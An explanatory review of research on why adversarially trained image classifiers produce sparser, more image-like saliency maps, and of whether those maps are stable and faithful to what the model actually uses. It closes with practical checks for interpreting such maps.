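The plain-gradient map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like static, with bright specks all over the picture. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that adversarially trained networks produce much cleaner maps, where a person can often make out the object. Their evidence was visual, and nobody had trained the networks for this effect. Later work measured and partly explained the effect, but a clean map isn't necessarily stable or faithful.

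### Measuring the cleaner maps

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how much the map resembles the image. Their alignment score is

α(x) = |xᵀ∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖₂,

where S is the score of the predicted class. It equals the image's full length if the gradient points along the image, and zero if the two are at right angles. For a linear two-class model with no constant term, it is also exactly the ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, so a more robust model of this kind must have more image-like gradients. For deep networks the link holds only approximately.

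The experiments used 16 networks for handwritten digits and a series of ResNet-50s for ImageNet. They varied robustness by penalising the squared gradient of the loss instead of using adversarial training, so the effect isn't specific to adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median size of the change needed to fool the network. On digits, it rose and then levelled off.

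Etmann and colleagues point out that alignment is an imperfect measure of interpretability. A black pixel has the value zero and adds nothing to xᵀ∇S(x), so alignment does not rise when a saliency map shows that a missing stroke makes a digit a 3 rather than an 8.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured sparsity instead, using the Gini index. The index is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero score. If a fraction f of the pixels have equal scores and the rest have zero, the index is 1 − f. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave sparser explanations on handwritten digits, on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and on two tables of data, with little or no loss of clean accuracy at a suitable budget. The result held for integrated gradients and for DeepSHAP,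 a version of SHAP for neural networks.

### Why ℓ∞ training makes gradients sparse

A one-layer model shows where the sparsity comes from. With weights w and a label y of +1 or −1, the worst ℓ∞ change lowers y·wᵀx by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises

g(ε‖w‖₁ − y·wᵀx),

where g is an increasing loss function. Each training step changes weight i in proportion to

y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ).

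Suppose the perturbation budget ε is 0.1 and two features have positive weights. If y·xᵢ averages 0.3 for the first feature, robust training tends to increase its weight. If y·xᵢ averages 0.04 for the second, which is less than ε, robust training shrinks its weight towards zero. Ordinary training would increase both weights.

For logistic regression, Chalasani and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty on the weights made explanations almost as sparse as adversarial training did. For deep networks with the same clean accuracy, the penalty was much less effective, so sparse weights can't fully account for the sparse explanations that adversarial training produces in those networks.

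Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, an October paper, extend the argument to two-layer ReLU networks. They minimise

average loss + ε·V + λ·W,

where W is weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights. V is the furthest an attacker can push the output in the harmful direction, divided by ε and averaged over the training examples. When ε is small, the network f is almost linear within the budget, so an ℓ∞ attacker can move its output by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. V is then the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

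In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.41. With a budget of 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the output by 0.1 if the weights are (1, 0) and by 0.14 if they are (0.71, 0.71), so ℓ∞ training favours the sparse weights. An ℓ2 attacker can move the output by 0.1 in both cases, so ℓ2 training favours neither.

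According to the theorem, as the numbers of examples and neurons grow and ε and λ shrink together, at least a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimizes the average ℓ1 norm of its gradient plus a constant times a measure of its complexity.

The assumptions differ from normal practice. They require two classes, one hidden layer, training that comes very close to the true minimum, and a perturbation budget that goes to zero instead of staying at 8/255. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy. The data must also have positive density everywhere in the input space, which seems unrealistic for photographs.

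The experiments suggest that the result also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. Lunk and colleagues measured gradients by their Hoyer sparsity, which is 1 for a gradient of (1, 0), 0 for (0.71, 0.71), and unaffected by the gradient's overall size. For two-layer networks that tell frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the theorem's own objective. It also rose with the training budget for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ℓ2 training didn't raise it, as the theory predicts. However, few of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, though most were very small.

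### Sparser maps, less stable by one measure

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) reports a drawback. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The block blurs the outputs of an early layer with a 3-by-3 filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the unblurred outputs.

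They measured sparsity with the Gini index and instability with a ratio called relative output stability, for which lower is better:

max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖,

where φ is the map, z the logits, and x′ a nearby image with the same predicted label. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

| Data and method | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, adversarial | Sparsity, smoothed | Instability, ordinary | Instability, adversarial | Instability, smoothed |
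|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
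| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's sparsity rose from 0.49 to 0.68, as if the credit had shrunk from 51% of the pixels to 32%. Its instability worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. Smoothing removed only 0.01 of that increase, whereas on Fashion-MNIST it removed about two thirds of the increase. Mean and median filters gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, a median filter lowered the plain gradient's instability to 10.01, below the ordinary network's, but raised that of integrated gradients to 11.94.

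The rise in instability may partly come from the formula. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.1, for a ratio of 2. A robust network whose map changes by 12% and whose logits change by 0.05 scores 2.4, which is worse even though its map changed less. The formula also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's score, which inflates the result for sparse maps because most of their scores are close to zero. When Bhusal and colleagues instead added random noise to the images and compared the maps before and after, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing made them more stable still.

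Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. Smoothing changed accuracy by less than half a point on the first two datasets but lowered it by another 4.2 points on Imagenette. The Imagenette results deserve the least weight because each step of the training attack was twice the size of the whole budget, and the trained network was only 12.2% accurate under attack.

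In one study, 65 graduate students who had worked in computer vision rated plain-gradient maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced them.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible, side by side | 15% | 27% | 58% |

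Participants clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but they couldn't tell which pixels the network had used. They also gave the lowest trust ratings to maps from the network with the highest clean accuracy.

### Other ways to train for stable maps

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) compares several training methods under an attack that directly targets the attribution map. Its sensitivity score, which runs from 0 to about 2, is the largest distance between the normalised maps before and after the attack, minus a penalty for changing the model's output. All networks were trained from scratch on Imagenette.

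| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

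Adversarial training cut the ResNet's sensitivity by about two thirds, which supports the view that it makes explanation maps harder to manipulate. A penalty on the squared gradient of the loss, much like the one Etmann and colleagues used, reduced sensitivity further, but training with it took about four times as long as ordinary training.

The paper recommends a large learning rate, which adds almost no computation. In a valley of the loss with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. Training can settle there only if h is below 2/η, so a learning rate of 0.1 allows curvatures up to 20, while 0.5 allows only 4. A large learning rate therefore limits curvature with respect to the *weights*. The paper proves, under several assumptions, that it also lowers curvature with respect to the input, which controls how far a small change to the input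 can move a gradient map.

The method doesn't work for explanations based on a standard transformer's attention weights. These weights have to sum to 1, and a large learning rate lets them concentrate on a few patches, which makes them easier to shift. Removing the sum-to-1 constraint restored the benefit, but a developer then can't reuse pretrained weights. The scores also varied widely between images (0.10 ± 0.2 for the ResNet with a large learning rate), so small differences in the table mean little.

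In the row for softplus swapped in after training, the ResNet's maps became perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Stable maps are therefore not enough to show that a model is reliable.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to control which regions the map highlights as well as how stable it is. Their loss adds two penalties to the usual adversarial terms, one for changes in the map under attack and one for differences between the map and a guide image. Earlier methods needed people to mark the relevant regions by hand, whereas Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the input as the guide. This saves labour, but brightness is a poor measure of relevance. On a photograph of a black dog in snow, the loss would favour a map that highlights the snow.

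Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose sharply, for example from 77.4% for the best alternative to 98.2% on one dataset and from 7.3% to 55.7% on another. The comparison left out standard PGD training, so it doesn't show how much the explanation terms contributed. On seven of eight datasets, removing the highlighted region lowered the model's confidence more than it did for an ordinarily trained network, so the maps found regions the model needed. But keeping only that region also lowered confidence more on seven of the eight, so the regions were usually less sufficient for the prediction than those highlighted for an ordinary network.

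### Whether a clearer map is a truer one

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that a map made from a single logit may be unrelated to the classifier's decision. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the map without changing any prediction.

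In a two-class model with logits 2x₁ and 0, the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), so a gradient explanation gives x₁ all the credit. Adding 10x₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 10), which gives x₂ 83% of the credit although it has no effect on the probabilities. Adversarial training can't prevent this, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. A developer could add such a function to every logit of a robust network without changing its robust accuracy.

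Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits, or of the log-probability, solves this problem. In the example, the gradient of the difference is (2, 0) both before and after. Even this gradient can mislead if the function has a tiny, rapid ripple. For example, the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x) has slopes of up to 10. Adversarial training barely penalises it because it can't change the output by more than 0.002. Penalising the gradient directly would discourage the ripple more strongly.

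This doesn't explain why gradients look structured when they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly estimates how typical the image is of its class. The gradient for a dog image would then point towards a more typical dog, so the map would look like a dog whether or not those pixels decided the prediction. When they trained CIFAR-100 networks to improve that estimate, the maps became cleaner and better at picking out unimportant pixels. Training networks to worsen the estimate made the maps worse in both respects.

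In one test, Srinivas and Fleuret used one network's gradients to explain another's predictions. Gradients from their specially trained networks were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary network could do without. So the clean gradient maps contain information about which pixels matter for the task, but much of it can't be specific to the network being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture that adversarial training works the same way.

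In an example that fits their account, Lunk and colleagues computed maps for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" from a photograph of a hummingbird. The ordinary network produced noise, but the adversarially trained networks produced sparser, more structured maps even for these wrong classes. A sparse, structured map is therefore weak evidence that the picture supports that class.

#### The case for robust gradients

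Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) give the best reply in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, and trained new networks on each. If gradients highlight informative pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

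For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative at every fraction of pixels kept, and the difference grew when training used larger perturbations. Because the test trains new networks, it shows which pixels are informative but not which ones the original network used.

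Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined its label. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in either the top or bottom half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. All the networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were using the digit. Ordinary networks' gradients still highlighted both halves, while adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

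When the digit was always at the top, ordinary gradients were correct too. The error seems to come from training on images with the digit in either half, which makes the network's score sensitive to small changes in both. In a simplified version with ten positions, five of which could hold the signal, an ordinary network's gradient was equally large at all five. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.35 had a large gradient only at the position that held the signal in that image.

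This is evidence of greater faithfulness, but it comes from very simple pictures, and results on ordinary images are weaker. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Adversarial training improved faithfulness in three of their six comparisons, including both on CIFAR-10, left it unchanged in one and lowered it very slightly in two. Such comparisons between networks are also hard to interpret, because a robust network may react differently to missing pixels regardless of what the explanation map shows.

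### Reading a robust model's map

A bright region on a robust image classifier's saliency map is good evidence that small changes there would change the score, and fair evidence that the region contains information about the label. It doesn't show that the model has a sensible reason for its answer. Adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds, and such a network's map may be clean but highlight mostly background, such as grass.

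A dark region of the map is harder to interpret. As the two-input network in the previous section showed, the plain gradient can be zero for an input that the model depends on. ℓ∞ training also pushes small gradients towards zero, so a robust model's map may leave out many weak influences that matter together. Before claiming that a model ignores something, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray, a practitioner should cover it up and see whether the predictions change.

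A few quick checks make the map more trustworthy. Practitioners should compute it from the log-probability or a difference between logits, and compare it with the map for a wrong class. If the two look alike, the map mostly shows what is in the picture. Pasting a meaningless patch into some images, as Shah and colleagues did, tests whether the map highlights something the model has been shown not to use.

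The map also describes only the model that produced it. A developer who deploys an ordinary network can't explain it with the cleaner maps of a robustly trained copy, because the two networks may rely on different features. Better maps alone usually don't justify losing ten points of clean accuracy, so a larger learning rate or a gradient penalty is worth trying first.
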